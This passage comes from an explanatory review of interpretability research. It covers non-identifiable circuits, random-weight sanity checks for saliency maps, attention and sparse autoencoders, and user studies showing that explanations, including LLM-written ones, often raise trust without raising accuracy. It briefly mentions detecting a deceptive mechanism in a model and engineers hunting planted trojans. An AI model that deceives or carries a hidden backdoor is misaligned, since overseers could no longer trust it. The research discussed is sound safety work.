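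Evidence suggests that the problem persists in larger models, though its extent varies. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of it in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour, because a network has so many subnetworks that some add up to nearly the same result. But the proof relies on superposition, which is disputed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of chosen groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

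*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers make when looking for a circuit, and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Two careful teams could therefore publish conflicting accounts of how the same model works.

Circuit analysis can still be useful. A circuit that reproduces a behaviour identifies one set of components sufficient for it, which can be enough to predict or change what the model does. But the results show that passing this test isn't enough to establish that a circuit is the only one for that behaviour.

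### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats non-identifiability as the common cause of many of the field's failures. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and "asked" it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the fish whose signal predicted the emotional situations. The neuroscientists had tested many spots without correcting for those that would pass by chance. If 5% of unrelated spots pass, a scan with 10,000 of them will produce about 500 false discoveries.

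Several interpretability methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights, much as fMRI analysis once found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. A statistical correction eliminates some of these explanations, but the paper argues that the deeper problem has two forms, which need different remedies.

An explanation is *underspecified* if the observations fit many explanations and don't show which is right. The paper puts attribution, probes and sparse autoencoders mainly in this category. It proposes to fix the problem by restricting the explanations researchers consider, for instance by allowing only simple probes.

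A behaviour is *overdetermined* if the network has several mechanisms that would each produce it alone. Overdetermination mainly affects methods that intervene on the network, such as circuit discovery. The remedy is to test the network further, usually with more targeted interventions.

The paper illustrates overdetermination with a tiny network. Two neurons, A and B, each copy an input X that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. To test a circuit, a researcher sets every neuron outside it to 0 and checks whether the output still equals X. This leaves three candidates, which more interventions can separate:

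| | Output without intervention | Output if X = 0 and A is forced to 1 | Output if X = 0 and B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | X | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | X | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | X | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | X | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both neurons predicts all the results. A preference for small circuits would have ruled it out and given no reason to choose between the other two. So preferring simpler explanations, which helps with underspecification, can lead to the wrong answer when a behaviour is overdetermined.

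To generalise from this example, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simpler model that should answer a chosen set of questions about the network:

error of an explanation = average difference between its answers and the network's answers

The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the smallest error. The paper recommends that researchers state the questions and the candidate explanations, report the remaining error and the uncertainty, and compare the result with null models, such as networks with random weights. If several explanations remain, they should report all of them. Before the extra interventions, for example, the evidence about the tiny network would support only the conclusion that either neuron is sufficient.

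This remedy exposes ambiguity better than it removes it. In the example, the interventions that would distinguish the candidate explanations are obvious, but the paper concedes that finding such interventions in a large network is an unsolved problem. Researchers could also choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, though readers would see which questions they chose. The proposal doesn't apply to exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, or to studies of what people understand. For other research, it mostly narrows the claims that researchers may make, and they can still use the same methods.

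### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that a large model has a short, faithful explanation. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. They argue that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built something far smaller in the first place. They also quote Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago.

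Explaining a one-terabyte model in a one-kilobyte paragraph means compressing it by a factor of a billion. Even if engineers could delete 99% of the weights, the remaining ten gigabytes would be ten million times longer than the paragraph. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will write a complete account of a chatbot on one page, though it isn't a proof, because a short rule can generate a large file.

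This argument is much weaker against partial explanations. "This classifier relies on noodles to recognise woks" is short and true, and it helps an engineer fix the classifier even though nobody could rebuild the classifier from it. Explanations also don't have to fit in one person's memory. No programmer remembers all of a large operating system, but many can find and fix a fault in one part of it.

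Hendrycks and Hiscott accept some partial explanations. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists study without tracing every molecule, and recommend looking for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty. A direction that represents honesty is a very short description of something inside a very large model. Their objection is therefore to starting from individual neurons and circuits, and the size of the model doesn't show that this is the wrong place to start.

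Their point about edge cases is stronger. A short explanation leaves out exceptions, and exceptions are often where a model does something dangerous. They cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months identifying the components involved in one task. Those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly, so other parts of the model were presumably involved too. A partial explanation can therefore be correct in the cases researchers tested but fail in slightly different ones.

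The incompleteness of an explanation matters most for claims that a model will *never* do something. Researchers can show that a model can deceive by finding one deceptive mechanism, but if they find none in the part they have explained, they still have little evidence about the rest.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue the opposite view, that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They admit that the field's success depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Hendrycks and Hiscott likewise say it is only an assumption that processes a human could grasp exist. Neither side has a proof, so settling the disagreement depends largely on how much of real networks researchers manage to explain.

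## Control experiments with random and altered networks

The dead salmon was a useful control because everybody knew there was nothing to find in it. Interpretability researchers can create a similar control by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers. The network keeps its layers and connections but loses everything it learned. If a method describes what the network learned, its output should now be very different. If the output stays the same, the method was describing something else, such as the input image or the network's layout.

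### Saliency maps after the weights are gone

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this test to the most popular attribution methods. They made saliency maps for photographs using Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1. They then randomised the network's weights one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and remade the maps after each step until no trained weights were left. In another version, they randomised a single layer and left the rest alone. They also tested smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

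To compare two maps, they ranked each map's pixels by score and measured how well the rankings agreed, once using signed scores and once using absolute values. They also used two measures of image similarity.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a 3 might be labelled "7", and trained a network until it gave the assigned label for over 95% of the training pictures. It could only do this by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. A map that reflects how pictures relate to their labels should look different for this network and one trained on the correct labels.

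The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the layers, which gives sharper pictures. Its maps hardly changed as random values replaced the trained weights. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network.

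Integrated Gradients, and a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input, gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible after several layers had become random, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. A picture with two pixels shows how this can happen. Let the pixels be (1, 0), where 0 is black, and let the model be linear:

weights (2, 5): gradient (2, 5), gradient × input (2, 0)

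weights (−3, 1): gradient (−3, 1), gradient × input (−3, 0)

The gradient changes completely, but the product of gradient and input highlights only the first pixel both times, because multiplying by a black pixel always gives zero. On handwritten digits with a black background, such a map will trace the digit whatever the weights are, and someone who ignores whether its values are positive or negative could take it for a good explanation.

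Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of pictures could have produced these failures. If a picture contains only a digit, a correct map for a trained network would highlight the digit, but the map for a random network might highlight it too. The two maps could therefore match even if the method works.

They therefore designed tasks in which the maps for trained and random networks should differ. In one, they pasted together two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso's group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. It also did well when they added a rectangle or a circle to a digit and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit.

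These experiments refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. But for ordinary photographs of single objects, its map still can't show whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also didn't repeat the test with shuffled labels. They accept that nobody should debug a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on the model, but they doubt that passing the test means much, since the gradient and Guided Backpropagation can both pass, and passing gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

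### Attention weights that could have been different

Language researchers had a similar argument about attention. The networks in question were LSTMs, an older design that reads a text word by word and produces a list of numbers *h* for each word. An attention layer then combines the lists:

summary = *a*₁*h*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*h*ₙ

The weights *a* add up to 1, and the network computes its answer from the summary. A large weight on "brilliant" in a film review does not by itself show that the network called the review positive because of that word.

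In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace disputed the claim that attention weights explain a model's predictions. According to *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), they took trained networks and shuffled the attention weights among the words. They also searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction nearly unchanged. Very different weights often gave almost the same answer, so Jain and Wallace concluded that the original weights could not be a faithful explanation.

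Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that alternative attention weights were too easy to find. An average film review in the data has 179 words and the network outputs one number, so many sets of weights will produce the same number. Jain and Wallace had also chosen new weights separately for every review, without showing that any trained network would use them. In any case, Wiegreffe and Pinter considered attention one explanation and didn't claim it was the only one.

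The simplest control in "Attention is not not Explanation" was to force the network to give every word equal weight. This made almost no difference on two sets of news articles, so those datasets could not be used to test whether attention explains anything. On one of them, the network scored 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned weights, where 1 is a perfect score. Another control was to train eight networks from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies anyway. It varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so it is less remarkable that Jain and Wallace found alternative weights.

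In their most informative control, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the LSTM's attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If those weights identify important words, they should help this network too. The researchers compared them with equal weights and with "adversarial" weights, which came from an LSTM they had trained to attend differently from the original.

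| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Single sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

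The LSTM's weights helped in all four tasks, so they weren't arbitrary. The adversarial weights were much worse guides in three of the tasks. In the fourth, anaemia, they worked just as well as the originals, which is what Jain and Wallace would have predicted.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also accepted part of the original case. Jain and Wallace had found that attention agreed poorly with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the effect of deleting the word, although those two agreed well with each other. Serrano and Smith tested this by removing words and measuring how soon the prediction flipped. Attention multiplied by its gradient ranked the words better than attention alone, according to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021). *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) recounts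 that some later researchers concluded that the answer depends heavily on the task. That seems right, given how much the four rows of the table differ.

### One neuron in three datasets

A researcher can also change the data instead of the network. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this, partly by accident, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They chose a neuron in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They then ran a large collection of sentences through the model and read the ones that activated the neuron most.

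In one dataset, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Other datasets suggested different labels, and sentences from a collection of books suggested a third. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports that annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

Part of the reason may be that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. A dataset's top sentences are those furthest along the neuron's direction within that region, and what they share may be a coincidence specific to that region. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguished directions that have a meaning throughout the space from those that have one only locally and those that mainly separate datasets. They found some directions with a consistent meaning across datasets, so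 the result doesn't show that BERT's activations are meaningless.

This control requires a more varied collection of text but no extra training. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used it for neurons that promote a particular next word. Each neuron's most activating prompts came from at least two parts of a very mixed text collection. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responded most strongly in only one kind of text.

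### Autoencoders on networks that learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders were supposed to improve on single neurons. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) gave them the test that Guided Backpropagation had failed. They used Pythia, a family of language models of the same general type as GPT-2 (transformers), in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained autoencoders on several versions of the model:

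- the normal trained model
- a model whose weights were all random, with the same average and spread as the trained weights
- the same, except that it kept the trained lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input and output
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every input token, so that the same word never looked the same twice

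The last version is the true dead salmon, because even the text is gone.

Each autoencoder's score was based on 100 dictionary items picked at random. A large language model read some passages that activated each item and wrote a description of it, such as "the colour black". The model was then given passages with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens had activated the item. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

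Random and trained models got similar scores in many settings, and both did far better than the version with noise. The accuracy with which the autoencoders rebuilt the activations followed broadly the same pattern. Training the autoencoders for longer or using different settings didn't remove the similarity.

A few examples from layer 24 of the largest model suggest why. In a fully random model, one item responded only to the word "vegetables" and scored 0.960. An item in the trained model responded to phrases like "also, note that" and scored 0.795. The random model's item is easier to describe, though the trained model's may well be more interesting. A random network can still distinguish "vegetables" from other words because the word enters it as the same list of numbers every time.

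A little algebra shows that random weights can also preserve superposition. Suppose the input *x* is a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary *D*, so that *x* = *Dz* and most entries of *z* are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions have changed, but the output still combines only a few of them. An autoencoder could find this structure even though the network did not create it. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks only preserve the structure or also add to it.

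One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones: how widely each dictionary item's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. It stayed low in random models because most items responded to one token or a few. Only trained models had items that responded to many different tokens and were still easy to describe.

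The paper's first version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The January 2026 revision is titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which describes the evidence better. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models. They tested one family of models on one collection of text and mostly used one model to write the descriptions. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought the automatic scoring partly explained them, which is compatible with the revised title.

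### Dictionaries of random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. They began with artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They gave each of 3,200 made-up concepts a random direction in a 100-dimensional space and generated activations that combined about 20 concepts at a time. Then they trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 dictionary items and the right level of sparsity.

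A correct answer existed, because in 100 dimensions it almost always takes 101 random directions to cancel out, well above the 2 × 20 that guarantees a unique description. When all concepts were equally common, three of the four autoencoders accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations but missed nearly all the concepts; one recovered 3 of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some concepts were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, mostly the common ones.

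Heap and colleagues had found that autoencoders could recover artificial concepts almost perfectly, but with only two concepts per dimension, compared with 32 here. So good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right concepts, especially when there are many concepts per dimension.

For the experiments on real models, mainly Google's Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted autoencoders. The first had random dictionary directions that stayed fixed during training. The second had random detectors, which determine when each dictionary item is active. The third could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles.

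According to the abstract, these baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders, but this depends mostly on the third kind. The third kind explained 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained autoencoder and 58% and 60% for the two stricter kinds. In a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language people speak there, fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72–0.74. The third kind reached 0.78 in one setting, while random directions scored 0.57–0.62 and random detectors 0.63.

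The third kind is much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point *r* can be

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*v*

where *v* is any direction at right angles to *r*. It can therefore have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept that the autoencoder has discovered. Two random directions in a layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The allowed movement leaves plenty of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues chose this limit because they had noticed that ordinary autoencoders also stay near their random starting points while most of the improvement happens. This is a reason to doubt that the final directions are uniquely right, but it doesn't make them random.

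The most damaging result for the metrics comes from a strict control on a common test of whether a single dictionary item can identify a concept, such as positive sentiment. Fully trained dictionaries scored 0.70 and dictionaries with random detectors scored 0.65, where chance is 0.50, so the random detectors achieved three quarters of the improvement over chance. With 73,728 items to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

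Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Their results support that, since fully trained SAEs clearly beat the strict controls at reconstruction and editing, so those measures detect some learning.

### Patching a direction that the model ignores

Activation patching copies activations from a model's run on one input into its run on another. It is supposed to avoid these problems because it tests causes. To test a direction, a researcher copies only the part of the activations that lies along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that copying that part can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use the direction.

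In a toy example with two neurons, the first records some fact X as +1 or −1 but has no effect on the rest of the model. The second would affect the output if its activation changed, but it is always 0. The activations are therefore (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and neither neuron passes information about X to the output.

Now the researcher tests the diagonal direction (1, 1). Copying this part from the run with X = 1 into the run with X = −1 gives

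(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second neuron is now 1, a value it never takes by itself, and the output changes, so it looks as if the diagonal carries X. If she copies only the second neuron, the part that can affect the output, nothing changes, because that neuron is 0 in both runs.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda consider this last check a good reason to distrust such directions. They also argue that misleading directions should be common, appearing in any layer of neurons between two parts of a circuit that pass information about a feature from one to the other. But they are cautious about the word "illusion", because using it means assuming that explanations in terms of whole components, such as layers and attention heads, should take priority over explanations in terms of directions. They aren't sure that they always should.

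In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu and colleagues contested the argument. Whatever the effect is called, the toy example shows that patching only tests what happens when someone forces a change along a direction. Showing that the model makes such changes itself requires a further check.

### What a failed control rules out

Suppose 90 of 100 dictionary items from a trained model get a good description score, and so do 88 of 100 from a random one. A good score then raises the odds that an item came from the trained model by a factor of only 90/88, or about 1.02. Even a very high score is therefore nearly useless as evidence of learning. It is also weak evidence about the autoencoder itself, which might have found important items that this score can't pick out. If steering a model with one of those items changes its behaviour as predicted,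 that result is still valid despite the failed control.

The control also has to match the claim. A random network still has a structured architecture and processes structured text, so an autoencoder can find patterns in its activations. That result is a problem for the claim that an autoencoder has found what the model learned, but not for the weaker claim that it finds patterns in activations.

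Such controls were well known by 2026 but apparently not yet routine. Heap and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues, and the dead-salmon paper were all still urging other researchers to adopt them. The first two groups had also found widely used scores that could not replace such controls. Computing time may be part of the reason the controls were not routine. Adebayo and colleagues only had to recompute a map, while a random version of the largest Pythia model needs its own autoencoders, which took about 70 hours on a single high-end chip, roughly doubling the experiment's computing time.

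## Experiments on whether explanations help people

Grad-CAM's maps pass the control with random weights, but a person looking at one may still learn nothing useful. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to give them to people and measure what those people do.

DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, included a series of experiments on whether explanations help people. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) describe the programme's goal as helping users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, divide the work into building more explainable models, designing ways to present the explanations, and studying the psychology of explanation. One participating team wrote in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) that it was hard to find reasonable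 quantitative measures for the user studies.

These experiments are difficult partly because understanding, trusting and managing a system are different things, so researchers have to measure prediction, trust and the quality of decisions separately. A loan officer may trust a model without being able to predict what it will do, or predict it well and still accept its mistakes.

### Predicting what a model will do

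Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, began with a model simple enough to read. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. Some of them could see its formula:

price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

Some participants saw a formula with eight features, and others saw only the predictions of one of two models. The two models agreed on almost every apartment, so the groups differed mainly in how the researchers presented the model.

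In the first experiment, 998 participants had a model and 252 did not. After ten practice apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict for each of 12 more, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the short formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. Everyone with a model would have done better, on average, by copying its predictions for the ordinary apartments.

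One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made the prediction far too high. People who could see a formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices closer to those in the rest of the United States. This difference disappeared in a third experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but a message pointing out the odd combination of rooms largely removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment.

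In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations helped people predict neural networks' answers. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one test, students studied 16 examples with the network's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs, then repeated the predictions after studying the same examples with explanations. The network was wrong on half of the test inputs, so students couldn't do well just by knowing the right answers. In the other test, they saw an input and the network's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered version of the input.

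Before they saw explanations, students predicted the network's answers correctly 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes. LIME raised the figure for incomes by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9. Prototype, which explains an answer by showing a similar known case, raised accuracy on altered inputs by 10 points, with a margin of error of 9. The other three methods, including one that combined all the explanations, produced no clear improvement.

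Even these two successes are uncertain. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, so one could easily look significant by chance. The margins of error were also wide enough that the methods that seemed to fail may have helped moderately.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who gave an explanation a higher rating were more likely to predict the network's output correctly. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings but didn't clearly help students make these predictions. A researcher who only asks people to rate explanations could therefore choose the wrong method.

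Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger study of saliency maps, with 1,150 crowd workers and six attribution methods. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a map for each. They then predicted the classifier's answers to seven new pictures without maps. One control group got maps from a program that marked eye-catching regions without using the classifier.

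The classifiers distinguished huskies from wolves (using the background), one family of leaves from another, and kit foxes from red foxes. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds; guessing would score 50%. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of a picture.

| Maps shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
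| Eye-catching regions | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM was very helpful for the huskies and wolves, with a gain of 20 points. Once a map highlights the snow, the rule is easy to guess. None of the six methods helped with the foxes, where the classifier was wrong on half of the pictures. A map might show that a fox's ear matters without showing whether its shape, size or colour matters. Consistent with this, maps helped least when the highlighted regions looked similar in both classes.

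Colin and colleagues also measured faithfulness by erasing the pixels that each method marked as important. This was one of the main ways of comparing attribution methods, but methods that did well on it were not more useful to people, and may have been slightly less useful. The measure is also flawed because it favours methods that remove pixels in the same way as the test.

### Predicting what a neuron responds to

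A fair test of feature synthesis should ask people about neurons rather than the network's final answers. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did this with InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed participants synthesised images that strongly activated one of the network's channels, then asked which of two photographs would activate that channel more.

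Participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 92% when they saw ordinary photographs that activated the channel. The photographs are much easier to produce, and participants were also faster and more confident with them. This experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 gave the same result. People with experience of such networks did no better than people without it.

Synthesised images, the second-best method, might still help to separate features that nearly always appear together in photographs. If a channel responds to photographs of dogs, for example, a synthesised image might show whether it responds to the eyes or to the whole face. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 323 crowd workers. Each worker saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square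 covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that would activate the channel more.

Workers who saw no example images got 60% right. Those who saw synthesised images got 67%, and those who saw photographs did about equally well. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and got similar results. The synthesised images did help people learn something about the channels, but they had no clear advantage over photographs at the task that was supposed to justify feature synthesis.

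In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found that better image classifiers were no easier for people to interpret. They collected over 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 crowd workers about nine classifiers, which ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a model with 89 million. Some had trained on 400 million images instead of one million. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs were somewhat harder. With photographs as examples, people scored around 80% for all nine, but their scores fell sharply when the researchers asked about pictures with less extreme activations.

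Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had hoped that larger networks might have enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Their results are evidence against this for the models they tested. But they studied units one at a time, so the experiment can't show whether a direction across many neurons would have been easier to understand.

### Agreeing with the model and being right

Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions with a model's help. Alone, she would get 70 right and the model would get 80. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 56, only the model is right on 24, only she is right on 14, and both are wrong on 6. They agree on 62 questions, and she keeps those answers. Whether the model helps her depends on how she answers the other 38.

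| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the model when only it is right | 12 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| She follows the model when only she is right | 2 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Her final answer matches the model's | 62 + 12 + 2 = 76 | 62 + 18 + 8 = 88 |
| Her final answer is correct | 56 + 12 + 12 = 80 | 56 + 18 + 6 = 80 |

With explanations, she agrees with the model on 12 more questions, but she gains six correct answers and loses six, so her accuracy doesn't change. The explanations would look like a success in a study that measured only agreement.

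Persuasion can also improve accuracy without helping her notice mistakes. Suppose she follows the model in a share *s* of their disagreements, regardless of who is right. Then

correct answers = 56 + 24*s* + 14(1 − *s*) = 70 + 10*s*

If explanations raise *s* from 0.3 to 0.8, her score rises from 73 to 78. She would score 80 if she let the model answer everything, and 94 if she always knew whether to believe the model or herself.

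*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in many studies credited with showing the value of explanations, the model was more accurate alone than people were with its help. In one of them, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with a model's help, but the model alone scored 87%. The explanations might have helped people only by persuading them to defer to the model.

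To make teamwork possible, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The workers earned a bonus for accuracy and, on the reviews, a second bonus for scores higher than they could get by copying the model.

On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the model alone scored 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence scored 89%, better than either alone. People who also saw the most influential words highlighted scored 88%. On the other two tasks, too, people benefited from the model's help, but explanations added no significant further benefit. This was also true when a person wrote the explanations.

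Bansal and colleagues found that, on beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most of its mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, so people may have learned to be careful.

On beer reviews, the person-written explanations also raised participants' opinion of the model's help without significantly improving their decisions. The share who called the help useful was 57% when they saw only the model's answer and confidence, and 70% when they also saw the explanations.

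### Explanations written by language models

Highlighting words is a crude way to explain an answer. A language model can instead write an argument for its answer, but most recent evidence suggests that these arguments make people trust the answer more without helping them judge it better.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw only an AI's prediction with people who also saw explanations of varying persuasiveness. The explanations made people rely more on the AI but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. People who saw only the prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Those who also saw explanations were worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, and their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. The comparison of reliance on right and wrong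 predictions was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested both reasoning traces, which are the text a model writes while working on a problem, and explanations written after the answer. Both made people more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was correct. The participants could not check the answers, which is realistic for a patient asking about a rare disease but less so for a programmer who can run the code.

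People don't seem to find raw reasoning traces easy to follow, either. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated the comprehensibility of DeepSeek R1's traces at 3.46 on average, compared with 4.55 for summaries of them. Hase and Bansal's results give some reason to distrust such ratings, but a trace that people can't follow is unlikely to help them catch a mistake.

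*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports the opposite result for decisions. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something, with and without explanations from a language model. Explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The sample is small, and an explanation that argues for an answer also reveals it, so the gain might have come from the answers alone unless the volunteers could see them in both conditions. That would resemble the older studies in which people improved by deferring to a better model.

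Whether explanations help may also depend on the task. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Limpijankit and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations were more useful for predicting a language model's behaviour on tasks that need skill than on those that need knowledge. A plausible reason is that a method carries over from one problem to the next, while knowing why a model named one capital city does little to help predict whether it knows another. The same paper warns against using language models in place of human participants, because they can predict the answers without using the explanations.

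### Experts and longer tasks

Most of these participants were crowd workers doing the task for the first time. Colin and colleagues' participants spent about five to eight minutes on it, and Bansal and colleagues' spent about a quarter of an hour. A radiologist who used the same tool for a year could compare its explanations with what she knows about lungs and might learn when they mislead her, or she might stop reading them. Short experiments on guessing prices or judging beer reviews can't show which is more likely.

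The use of experts in the neuron experiments only partly addresses this concern. They knew about neural networks, but the task was to match pictures, which nearly everyone does well. An engineer looking for a fault or a planted trojan has to decide what to test next, and knowledge of networks should matter more there.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' own work is an example of this. Their model's formula seemed to distract participants, but it helped the researchers design the test. They needed apartments that the model would badly overprice, and they could see from the formula that it put an unreasonably high value on extra bathrooms, so they used an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom.

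## Tests that hide a known flaw in the model

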